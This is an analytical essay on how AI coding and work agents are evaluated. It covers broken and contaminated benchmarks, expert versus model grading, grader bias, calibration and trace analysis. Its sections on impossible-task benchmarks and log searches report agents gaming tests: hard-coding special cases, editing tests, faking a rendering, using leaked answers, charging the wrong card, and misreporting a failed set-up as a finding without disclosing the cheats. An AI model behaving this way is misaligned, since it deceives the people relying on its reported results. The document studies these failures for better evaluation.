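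OpenAI's second reason was contamination, meaning that the models' training data included the tasks or their solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, and each model reproduced original fixes or exact details of the descriptions for some of them. Gemini 3 Flash could do this when given only a task's identification number.

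This is strong evidence of exposure, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points exposure added to any model's score. Faulty tests lower scores and remembered answers raise them, so a score of 80% could be too high or too low.

OpenAI recommended a newer suite, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later the same year. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. AI agents supervised by humans judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and engineers in a separate review judged 34.1% broken.

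Even by the lower figure, only 72.6% of the tasks are sound, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some broken ones. Some tests check too little and accept incomplete fixes, which explains part of the gap, but the same review found this fault in only 4.1% of tasks. On the other broken tasks it passed, at least 3.6% of the total, the model either guessed an unstated requirement, knew it already, or faced a task that was less broken than the reviewers thought. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the suite after some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

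No single benchmark has replaced SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for testing models. Issues and pull requests from real projects were written by people who could ask each other questions, so they often make poor test tasks.

### Passing a test without doing the task

Models sometimes pass a test by a shortcut that defeats its purpose. Ordinary benchmarks can't measure this well, because a pass may come from either a real solution or a shortcut. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* from tasks that can't be solved honestly. They changed an expected value in a test, or added a second test that contradicts the first, so that no program could both follow the written description and pass. They told the agents to give priority to the description, so any pass counts as cheating.

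GPT-5 cheated on 76% of multi-file tasks adapted from SWE-bench Verified with one altered value, and on 54% with contradictory tests. It cheated on only 2.9% of small single-function problems with one altered value. The shortcuts included editing the tests against instructions and writing code that treats the tested input as a special case.

Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, ran newer models on the single-function problems. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated in 21.7% of the impossible tasks, Opus 5.5 in 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 in 1.7%. In every case, the agent wrote a special case for the failing input. In 16 of the 55 cheats that Ghosh analysed, it did so before running any tests, so repeated failures do not explain the cheating well.

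These rates apply only when honest success is impossible, so they don't measure how often agents cheat on ordinary work. The situation can still arise in practice, because real projects also contain wrong tests, as OpenAI found in its audits.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used 30 tasks that an agent can solve honestly, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The agent could see tests of single features, such as joining two tables in a database. Hidden tests combined the same features, as real users would. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. The largest gap was 21 points in tasks with a reference solution under 10,000 lines and 100 points in those over 25,000 lines.

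Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", the usual term for exploiting a flawed measure of success. That seems too strong. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that just stored the answers to the tests, but an agent that builds two features separately and fails to connect them may only have made a mistake. Both results are equally misleading to someone who relies on the visible tests.

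Cheating also makes it harder to measure a model's ability. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The model's measured ability depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

### Instructions, hidden tests and a second grader

The easiest remedy is to tell the agent not to cheat. Ghosh ran Sonnet 5.5 on the same 60 impossible tasks, adding a different sentence to its instructions each time. It cheated 22 times with no added sentence, 6 times with "This session is recorded." and once with a plain rule against special-casing tests. Its results on ordinary tasks didn't change. But instructions don't always work this well. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, strict wording cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on single-function problems with contradictory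 tests, but only from 66% to 54% on multi-file ones.

Zhong and colleagues also let agents stop and flag a task for a person. With this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on the multi-file tasks fell from 54% to 9% and OpenAI o3's fell from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Each flag takes some human time, but in these cases the test is wrong and a person should look at it.

Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost zero. It also lowered the agents' scores on the normal tasks, because they could no longer use the tests to find their mistakes. If agents can read the tests but not change them, they keep most of this benefit, but they can still write special cases for them. A developer can also let the agent work with one set of tests and hide another, as in *SpecBench*, but somebody then has to write both sets and keep the second one secret. SWE-bench also hid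 its tests from the agents, but the human fixes were public, and models learned some of them in training.

Stronger tests take a lot of expert work. For FrontierCode, Cognition's successor to this kind of benchmark, maintainers of 36 projects spent more than 40 hours on each of 150 tasks. Each task writer had to try to get a deliberately wrong solution past the tests, then write an unusual but correct one to see whether the tests would reject it. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, reports from its own measurements that FrontierCode has an 81% lower false-positive rate than SWE-bench Pro, where a false positive is a wrong solution that passes.

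FrontierCode adds a second grader for quality. Programs check the formatting and whether the patch touches only the files it should. Another check runs the agent's own tests on the old, broken code, where they should fail, because tests that pass there don't detect the bug. A language model then judges readability and design against criteria that the maintainers wrote. Some of these criteria are requirements for merging, and a patch that misses one scores zero. The patch that split its warning messages between `LOG_WARNING()` and the error output failed for this reason, which is fair only if a competent newcomer to the project would have known not to split them.

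In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 34.3% on FrontierCode's 100 hardest tasks. LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main* lists Claude Opus 5.5 first on the revised version in October, with 54.6%. Both figures are quality scores averaged over five runs, not the share of patches fit to merge. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the revised version scores a run zero if it consults a source containing the solution, and Cognition has since moved to version 2.0.

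A model can also look for cheating. Zhong and colleagues' model graders caught 86% to 89% of the cheats on single-function problems but only 42% to 65% on the multi-file tasks. Some agents had explained the wrong behaviour as "backward compatibility", and the grader accepted this explanation. Ghosh's newer grader caught all 55 cheats and flagged 5 of 202 honest runs, but only on single-function problems. The same 55 runs suggest that asking the agent for a final report is an even simpler check. The agent admitted the special case every time Ghosh asked for one, but Sonnet and Opus mentioned it in none of 52 cases without being asked.

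### Repair after feedback

METR cautions against treating the maintainers' rejections as a limit on what the models can do. The agents had one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise a patch after the maintainers comment on it. Many of the faults were also small. In the 2025 study, METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to get a patch that passed the tests ready to merge, about a third of the time the original developer took for the whole task. For all 15 patches, including those that failed, the average was 42 minutes.

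This is a good reason to believe that agents could get many more patches accepted, but it is less reassuring for a team that hopes to save reviewers' time. If half of the passing patches need more work, reviewers have to read all of them to find out which half, then write comments and read the new versions. In an earlier trial, METR also found that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, and the time spent on repairs may be part of the reason.

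Programs can provide some of the feedback, for example by sending back a patch that is badly formatted or adds functions without documentation. But more feedback from the same tests doesn't replace a reviewer. When Zhong and colleagues let agents resubmit after failed tests, the pass rate on normal tasks rose from 80% to 83%, and cheating on tasks with contradictory tests rose from 33% to 38%. In *SpecBench*, further rounds of work didn't reliably close the gap between visible and hidden tests, and sometimes widened it. The repair argument is therefore strongest where the feedback concerns something the tests don't measure.

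### Teams that don't read the code

Most pull requests that agents open on GitHub already get no human review, according to a 2026 study by Duma and colleagues that Qi and colleagues cite. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes how a team of three at StrongDM, a security-software company, started in July 2025 with the rule that humans should neither write nor review code.

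According to StrongDM's company blog, its team soon found ordinary tests inadequate because the agents passed narrow ones by writing code that always returned "true". The team now uses scenarios, which describe what a user wants to achieve from beginning to end, and often stores them outside the codebase, like the hidden tests in a benchmark. A language model judges the results, and the team measures "satisfaction", the share of all runs through the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. People still decide what the software should do, which scenarios it must handle and which constraints matter.

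The scenarios run against copies of the outside services that the product depends on, including Slack, Jira and the login service Okta. The copies let the team run thousands of scenarios an hour and test failures that would be dangerous on the real services. Willison (2026), who visited the team in October 2025, reports in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* that coding agents built the copies too, largely from the services' public documentation.

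McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 a day on model use for each engineer. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, puts this at $20,000 a month and says the method would interest him far less at that price. A company would have to compare this with what it now spends on reviewers, and with the cost of the faults that either method misses. McCarthy's account is evidence that a small team can build working software this way, but it gives no defect rates or comparison with reviewed code, so it is not evidence that the software is as safe as reviewed code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* also objects that existing legal frameworks assume somebody looked at the work.

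Having agents build both the product and the copies of services such as Okta is risky. If an agent misunderstands Okta's documentation the same way twice, the product will work with the copy and fail with the real service. StrongDM reduces this risk by requiring the copies to work with popular client libraries, the code that programmers use to connect to these services. Those libraries already work with the real Okta, so a copy that handles them correctly is probably accurate in the parts they use.

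Scenarios are less useful for checking how easy the code will be to change. For example, the split warning messages would have passed any scenario that checked only the output. METR thinks documentation and tidy code could matter less once agents do the maintenance, but considers this somewhat unlikely because large projects generally benefit from them. StrongDM's team could test this on its own product by tracking whether the agents need more attempts for each new feature as the code grows.

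## Professional work without a test: grades from models and from experts

A developer can run a patch to see what it does, but an expert or a model has to read a legal memo or a slide deck to judge whether it is good enough. An expert's review uses up much of the time that the agent saved. A model can review the work in minutes, but its user needs to know how often its verdicts are wrong.

### GDPval: comparison with a professional's work

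OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The occupations are the mostly digital ones with the highest total wages in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task is a request, usually with reference files, for a deliverable such as a report, a spreadsheet or a design drawing, and takes an expert seven hours on average. In an example from Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, the model acts as a police department's firearms training coordinator and writes a report for the chief on buying new duty rifles.

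Another expert in the same occupation grades each deliverable by reading the request and the files, then ranking the model's work against a professional's without being told which is which. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Each model attempted the 220 published tasks three times, and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour, so grading one model would take one person about a year of full-time work.

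Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the original study, where experts rated 47.6% of its deliverables at least as good as the professional's. A deliverable that loses the comparison may still be useful. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing deliverables, they most often judged the work acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of the verdicts were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in 23% the new expert thought GPT-5's version was better.

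Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a professional would save by trying the model once, checking the result, and doing the whole job personally if the result is not good enough. The expected time is

time = M + R + (1 − w) × H,

where M is the model's working time, R is the time for review, w is the model's win rate and H is the time the professional needs for the job. Review took 109 minutes on average and the job 404. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes and won 39% of the time, which gives 360 minutes in total, so the professional would work only 1.12 times as fast. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, the professional would be slower than without any model. A grader that took no time and made no mistakes would cut GPT-5's total to about 251 minutes, or 1.6 times as fast. Today's models win more often, which makes review a larger share of the remaining time.

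### The automated grader

OpenAI built such a grader from GPT-5. It compares two deliverables as the experts do and gives 1 if it picks the model's, 0 if it picks the human's and 0.5 for a tie. Patwardhan and colleagues define agreement as one minus the difference between two graders' scores, averaged over the deliverables. By this measure, agreement was 65.7% between the automated grader and experts and 70.8% among experts.

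A very crude rule would also do well on this measure, so the gap of five points is less impressive than it looks. A grader that always preferred the human's work, without opening any files, would agree with the experts about 87% of the time on GPT-4o's deliverables, ignoring ties, because GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons. The four OpenAI models with published win rates won 29% on average, so the rule would reach about 71% on their work. The comparison with the 65.7% figure is rough, since that figure also covers other companies' models, but it is still a good reason to measure a grader's errors on good work and on bad work separately.

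OpenAI marked 12 of the 220 tasks as ungradable. Some require the internet, for example to find and download music, and the grader has no access to it. Three tasks for software developers need programming languages other than Python, the only one the grader can run. Missing fonts can make a document look different from what a client would see, and the grader handles speech poorly and other sounds worse. OpenAI could fix all of these limits in the grader's tools without improving the grader's judgement.

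People still grade everything in the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 freelance projects that includes animation and 3D design. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, graders rated 15.8% of Claude Fable 5's deliverables at least as good as the professional's. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that an AI judge would have the same limits as the AI workers. In one project, an agent had faked a rendering, and someone discovered the fake only by opening the 3D model.

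### Epoch AI's own work as a test

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 had reached parity with the experts on GDPval by February 2026. The economic effects of AI were still small, and Epoch AI argues that benchmark tasks are too clean to predict them. OpenAI's data give this argument some support, since GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data.

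Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object to the choice of occupations. They think a test of the strongest models should focus on fields where those models are worth their price, such as chip design, and leave out government and real estate. The choice of occupations matters for forecasting the effects of AI, but it has little effect on whether the grades are correct.

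Epoch AI instead tested models on its own work. In the February article, a researcher gave Claude Opus 4.5 the data for a newsletter article and about forty comments over two rounds. The result looked fine but had so many small errors that the researcher would rather have started again.

The October round was larger. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each of six models had its own workspace and Google account, roughly the context a new employee would get, and one attempt without help.

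*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scored AI models' work against the criteria that Epoch AI applies to its employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 65%. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even though it had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's graphics to work from.

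Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score nearly the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6.2, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, had included the heading "Professional outputs that match industry standards". The two assessments may use different standards, since a report can be as good as a typical professional's and still not be one that a particular employer would publish.

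A model that meets 82% of the criteria on average can also fail to meet all of them on most tasks. If a task had ten criteria and the model had an 82% chance of meeting each, independently of the others, it would meet all ten only 14% of the time (0.82^10). In practice the criteria vary in difficulty, and Hong and colleagues suspect that the models tend to meet the easier ones. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports a lower rate of complete success on AA-Briefcase, a test by Artificial Analysis with projects built from thousands of emails, messages and transcripts. Claude Fable 5 met more of the criteria than any other model, but met all of them on only 3% of the tasks.

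Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Hong and colleagues dropped that task from the test, and Epoch AI now partly automates making such charts.

The results are best read as one employer's judgment. Epoch AI doesn't sell models, but its staff were assessing whether AI could do their own jobs, and their standards include a house style.

### Graders that prefer their own work

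Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. This is a serious problem if a model grades its own work. GPT-6 Astra mistook its own faulty set-up for a discovery, and it might have found the same explanation convincing if it had graded the report. The model would then be worst at catching the errors it is most likely to make. Owen and Bye (2026) answer the title question of *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". In machine-learning research, recent models achieved at most 15% of the improvement that a human-written paper had achieved.

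A grading model's bias toward its own work does no harm when all the candidates come from one model. Patwardhan and colleagues had GPT-5 pick the best of four GPT-5 deliverables, so a general bias toward GPT-5's work could not favour any one of them. The bias matters when the grader compares a model with a person or a rival model, or decides whether the work meets a fixed standard.

OpenAI's automated grader probably has this fault. It agreed less with experts about work by OpenAI's stronger models. Experts also disagree more with each other about strong work, but the grader came closest to their level of agreement on other companies' models, which suggests favouritism. A more capable grader may not solve the problem. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models in which Jinming Yang and colleagues found that greater capability did not reduce the preference and could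 increase it.

Models may favour AI writing in general, so a grader from another company may still be biased. Researchers at Meta removed sections from published computer-science papers and had models write replacements. According to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), model judges preferred the replacements in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. Meta then developed graders that favour expert writing, but the human evidence that this improved the writing consists of 38 judgements. Of these, 18 came from authors rating sections of their own papers, who may also favour their own writing.

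Sometimes the AI's work really is better. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports that, in a Harvard study of feedback on unpublished papers, GPT-5.5 favoured reviews written by Claude over those of paid experts in 132 decided comparisons. Dolan's *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (2026) adds that former journal editors, who also compared the reviews blind, mostly made the same choice. Without the editors' judgments, it would have been unclear whether GPT-5.5 was biased or right.

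### Calibrating a model grader

To calibrate a grader, a developer compares its verdicts with those of experts on a sample of the work it will grade. The experts label each piece as acceptable or not without seeing the grader's verdict. The sample has to include both work the grader passed and work it failed, or the comparison will miss one kind of error. If the developer uses some of the labels to improve the grader's written criteria, they should measure error rates on the rest, because the revised criteria will fit the pieces that prompted the revisions unusually well.

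Sensitivity is the share of acceptable work that the grader passes, and specificity is the share of unacceptable work that it fails. One minus specificity is therefore the share of unacceptable work that the grader passes.

Let p be the true share of acceptable work. The grader passes most of this work and, by mistake, some of the rest, so the pass rate it reports is

q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

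Solving for p gives

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If the grader passes 80% of the work, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70, then p = 0.50 / 0.65 ≈ 0.77. For 1,000 deliverables, the numbers look like this:

| | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 731 | 69 | 800 |
| Grader fails | 38 | 162 | 200 |
| Total | 769 | 231 | 1,000 |

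The correction is small here because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. If only 40% of the work were acceptable, the same grader would report 56%. The formula corrects only the overall rate and can't identify the 69 bad deliverables among the 800 that passed, so a client may still receive any of them.

The labels limit how accurate the estimate can be. If experts label 200 deliverables and reject 50, a specificity of 0.70 measured on those 50 has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.13. This alone means the true rate could be anywhere between 71% and 81%. At the 109 minutes per review that GDPval's experts needed, 200 labels take about 363 hours. This is a lot of work for one estimate, but far less than reading every deliverable if the agent produces thousands.

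The formula fails when the grader's error rates change and the developer keeps using the old ones. A change in the share of good work does not break it, since that share, p, is what it estimates. Suppose a company switches to a new agent that makes as many mistakes as the old one but writes more persuasively, so the grader's specificity falls to 0.40. The true share of good work is still 77%, but the grader now passes 87% of the work. With the old specificity of 0.70, the formula estimates 88%, and the company wrongly concludes that the share of good work has risen by 11 points.

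The results for OpenAI's grader suggest that this could easily happen when a company replaces a weak model with a strong one, or with one from the same family as the grader. Training an agent to score well with the grader is even riskier, because it rewards any bad work that the grader accepts. The company should have experts label a fresh sample after every such change, and at intervals in between, because the requests change too.

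### Errors and disagreements

Calibration treats the experts' labels as correct, although GDPval's experts agreed with each other only 70.8% of the time. Some of this disagreement must come from mistakes. Schipper (2026), in *Eight reports, one bar*, judged eight entries to an AI safety competition and found, using a script to check for consistency, that the standard had dropped by three quarters of a level during the judging.

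Suppose one deliverable in each pair really is better, there are no ties, and experts disagree only because they make independent mistakes. For two experts to agree in 71% of cases, each would then have to be right about 82% of the time (0.823² + 0.177² ≈ 0.71). A perfect grader would agree with an expert 82% of the time, so the experts' agreement with each other would not be an upper limit for a grader. But if experts disagree because they value different things, there may be no better deliverable to identify. When they are evenly split over a pair, any verdict will match half of them.

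These two situations need an expert for different reasons. In the first, people can write down the criteria, but the model applies them badly. Few researchers would dispute that a pilot experiment should leave the models enough room to answer, yet GPT-6 Astra got this wrong. Better models could make an expert unnecessary for such checks, and better tools could do the same for the fonts and sounds that OpenAI's grader failed on. The developer would need new expert labels to know when the models or tools had become good enough.

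Better models can't remove the need for a person where experts disagree about what is good. In METR's study, for example, maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had merged. A model could learn to predict what a particular editor or law partner would prefer, but a person still has to decide whose preference counts.

A developer can get some idea of why experts disagree by giving them the same pair of deliverables again a few weeks later. If they often contradict their own earlier verdicts, much of the disagreement is noise, and averaging several verdicts will help. If each expert is consistent but they still disagree with each other, they could read each other's reasons, which GDPval's experts had to write down. Some will find that they had overlooked an error. The rest have a real difference of opinion, which their employer can settle by choosing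 a standard, as Epoch AI has for its charts. A model can then grade against that standard until the employer's preferences change.

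## Recording and reading agent runs at scale

A trace shows how an agent produced its final report or database row, but a busy agent produces far more traces than people can read. Developers therefore need a trace format that programs can search and a way to find the few runs that a person should read.

### A refund in five spans

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for telemetry, so that recordings from different companies' software can be combined. In its format, a trace consists of spans. Each span covers one operation, such as a call to a model or a tool, and has an identifier, a start time, an end time and a list of named values called attributes. It also carries the identifiers of the trace and of its parent, the span that started it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds standard names for what agents do, including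 `invoke_agent` for running an agent and `execute_tool` for a tool call.

Suppose Mei Davis has just confirmed that she wants to return the water bottle. The agent's next turn might leave this trace (the times and identifiers are made up):

| Span | Parent | Name | Seconds | Some attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | `invoke_agent returns` | 0.0–6.4 | conversation 88 |
| 2 | 1 | `chat model-x` | 0.1–2.9 | model-x; 3,900 tokens in, 80 out |
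| 3 | 1 | `execute_tool return_delivered_order_items` | 3.0–3.8 | order 204, item 17, card 2; result "return requested" |
| 4 | 3 | `UPDATE orders` | 3.2–3.6 | 1 row changed |
| 5 | 1 | `chat model-x` | 3.9–6.3 | model-x; 4,050 tokens in, 60 out |

All five spans share a trace identifier, so a program can pick them out from everything else the shop recorded that day. If the shop's database handles 50 updates in the same second, the program can't identify the one the agent caused from timestamps alone, but it can follow the parent link from span 4 to the tool call.

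A developer can see from this trace which item the agent returned, which card it chose, and that the call changed one row. The two model calls took 5.2 of the 6.4 seconds, so a faster database would save little time. If Davis complains that she received two emails about the return, the developer can check whether the agent called the tool twice or the tool ran its update twice. A program could also search every trace for false reports of a refund, or check each trace against written rules.

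Davis's "yes" is in the messages that the agent sent to the model in span 2, not in the attributes in the table. The shop has to decide whether to store those messages.

### Storage, privacy and changing names

An agent usually resends the whole conversation with every model call, so a recorder that saves the full input of each call stores the same messages repeatedly. If each of 20 calls adds 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the conversation ends up 20,000 tokens long, but the recorder stores 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 20,000 = 210,000 tokens. Saving only the new messages avoids this repetition, but the full input of a call must then be reconstructed. The OpenTelemetry conventions once called for recording each message as a separate event. According to Greptime (2026), a company that makes a database for telemetry, the project dropped this because long conversations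 produced large numbers of small events that were hard to search.

The messages also contain names, addresses and complaints, and the tool arguments identify orders and payment cards. A shop can delete these before it stores the trace, but then nobody can check whether the agent charged the right card. If the shop always replaced a given card number with the same code, that check would still be possible. This works less well for free text, where a customer may mention an illness or a death in the family to explain a cancelled trip.

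The conventions are still changing. TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI systems, reports that they now have their own repository but still had "Development" status in August 2026. One earlier version renamed the attribute for the model's provider from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`. Once the agent's software starts using the new name, an alarm that searches for the old one finds nothing, which looks the same as a day without problems. OpenTelemetry tries to prevent this by telling the makers of existing recording software not to change versions by default.

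### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, show what a search through many traces can find. The Princeton-led group spent about $40,000 to run agents 21,730 times, with nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. They recorded every model call, about 2.5 billion tokens in total. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 125,000 hours to read it all, or some 60 years of full-time work, although much of the text is presumably repeated.

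Having GPT-5 read all the runs once would have cost about $3,100 at the price Kapoor and colleagues list. They used it to search about a tenth of the runs, 2,184 transcripts from four benchmarks, with a tool called Docent. The user describes a behaviour in writing, and a language model flags the transcripts that match. The researchers first wrote these descriptions as simple questions, then revised them until each was close to a decision tree. On AssistantBench, a set of web-research tasks, the description of tool failures covers any run in which the agent fails at the same action at least twice in a row without changing its approach.

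People then checked samples of the flagged runs for three of the rules:

| Benchmark | What the rule looks for | Flags checked | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | Violated instructions | 49 | 87% |
| CORE-Bench | Agent verified its own results | 31 | 100% |
| τ-bench airline | Violated instructions | 36 | 94% |

They didn't measure how many cases GPT-5 missed, because that would have meant reading long transcripts it had not flagged. The search is therefore good evidence that a behaviour occurs, but weak evidence of how often.

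Some agents found the answers to the benchmark they were being tested on. In one AssistantBench task, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find the closest place to eat near a state park in Connecticut that was still open at 11 pm on Wednesdays. It found a dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, that contained this exact question and the answer, "McDonald's". The agent noted that the dataset seemed to be for testing AI systems, and then planned to check the restaurant's opening hours. Kapoor and colleagues count eight cases in which an agent found an answer like this. An agent that finds the answer may not use it, and at least one carried on searching by itself, but the score would be the same either way.

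CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers by running the papers' code. One agent guessed the results from what it already knew, and such a guess passes if it happens to be correct. Another responded to errors by writing invented values into the script.

The most expensive mistakes were in the airline tasks. An agent running Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method when the customer had a budget of $1,000. GPT-5 also completed a purchase with the wrong payment method. The comparison of final databases should catch a booking on the wrong card, but an agent that makes one gets the same zero as an agent that gives up and changes nothing, even though an airline would much prefer the second.

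These examples come from the agent whose results Princeton discarded because its instructions contained tasks from the test. The log search uncovered that leak after Kapoor and colleagues had spent about $1,000 on the runs. The agent's scores are therefore meaningless, but the wrong charges are still real errors, since seeing some of the test tasks in advance should have made mistakes less likely.

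The flags can also mislead readers about why a run failed. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming tasks, 98% of the unsuccessful runs contained a failed tool call, but so did 100% of the successful ones, so the presence of a failed call doesn't explain the failures. On AssistantBench, agents violated an instruction in 67% of failed runs and 45% of successful ones, which is more informative but doesn't show whether the violation caused the failure. Kapoor and colleagues note that finding out would require restoring the agent's state at the point of the error, correcting the error and letting the run continue, which they couldn't afford to do.

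### How often the automated reader is wrong

Several members of the same group later measured both kinds of error on a harder question. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, asked whether failures in τ-bench's 50 airline tasks were the agent's fault or the benchmark's. They gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the transcript, the policy and the answer key, and compared the models' verdicts with their own manual review, which found 25 faulty tasks. Amazon's earlier review by hand provides a human comparison:

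| Reader | Tasks flagged | Faulty tasks found (of 25) | False alarms (of 25 sound tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 9 |
| Amazon's reviewers | 24 | 20 | 4 |

The models missed fewer faults than Amazon's reviewers but raised two to three times as many false alarms. Checking only GPT-5's flags would save a person little work, since they would have to examine 35 tasks instead of 50, and they would miss two faults. Kirgis and colleagues had early results from the automated search before they finished their own review, which may make the models' recall look better than it is.

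The flags in the 2025 study were far more reliable, probably because most of the questions were narrower. A model can check the transcript to see whether an agent made the same failed click three times, but to decide whether the answer key contradicts the airline's policy, it has to work out the right answer itself. The share of faulty tasks here was also unusually high. With GPT-5's false-positive rate of 48%, a search for something rare would produce mostly false alarms.

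When Kirgis and colleagues removed the 25 faulty tasks, half of the total, the average pass^5 of 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The agents had almost never passed a faulty task in all five trials; if they never had, the average would have doubled to 41.6%. The automated search considered only failed runs, so it could find faults that lowered scores but not faults that raised them, such as a refusal task that an agent can pass by doing nothing. The corrected score may therefore be too high.

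The traces also revealed a difference between two agents with roughly equal pass^5. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to break the policy under this pressure. The difference would matter to an airline choosing between them, since some of its customers will also push for exceptions.

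One objection is that a model that reads traces needs checking as much as the agent does, and so does whatever checks that model. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one particular behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. They add that the purpose determines which errors matter. Someone looking for a rare disaster, such as a deleted database, can tolerate false alarms, because a person can check each one quickly, but can't tolerate misses. Someone estimating how often agents cheat has to know the rates of both false alarms and misses. This answers the objection well for rare disasters, as long as there are few enough false alarms to check.

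How much of a run a judge sees makes a large difference to the faults it catches. *trajectory-judge* (2026) reports that a model judge given only the outcome caught 34% of the runs in which an agent had called the wrong tool. A judge with 14 billion parameters, small by current standards, caught all of them when it read each step. Hand-written rules caught every made-up argument and every skipped precondition, but none of the wrong tools. A developer could leave those two faults to the rules, which cost almost nothing to run, and pay for a model only where the rules fail. Advani's judges had a vaguer task, deciding whether a customer-service run had succeeded, and did little better than guessing.

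Developers can test their own readers on TRAIL, a set of 148 OpenTelemetry traces with 841 marked errors, described in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026). Its strictest measure counts an error as found only if the reader names both the right span and the right error type. A good result on TRAIL doesn't guarantee a good result on another agent's traces, because a judge's error rates can depend on the traces it reads, as *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues mathematically.

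### Notes that nobody read

An accurate reader helps only if its findings lead to action. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that their company, Lumivate, built to take orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in 100 test conversations, but the automatic pass/fail check flagged none of them.

In a set of 220 conversations, the model that read them wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. Of these notes, 114 concerned the shopping cart or the step where the customer confirms the order. The model could score a conversation only on intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". The automatic check didn't use those scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no answer or failed one of a few fixed tests.

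A note may not describe a real defect. In another batch, a second round of review confirmed only 85 of 147 suspected problems. Somebody should still have looked at the notes, but a company that saw only the pass rate would have had no reason to. A correction formula would not help either, because a check that never flags anything gives a defect rate of zero whether the true rate is 1% or 50%.

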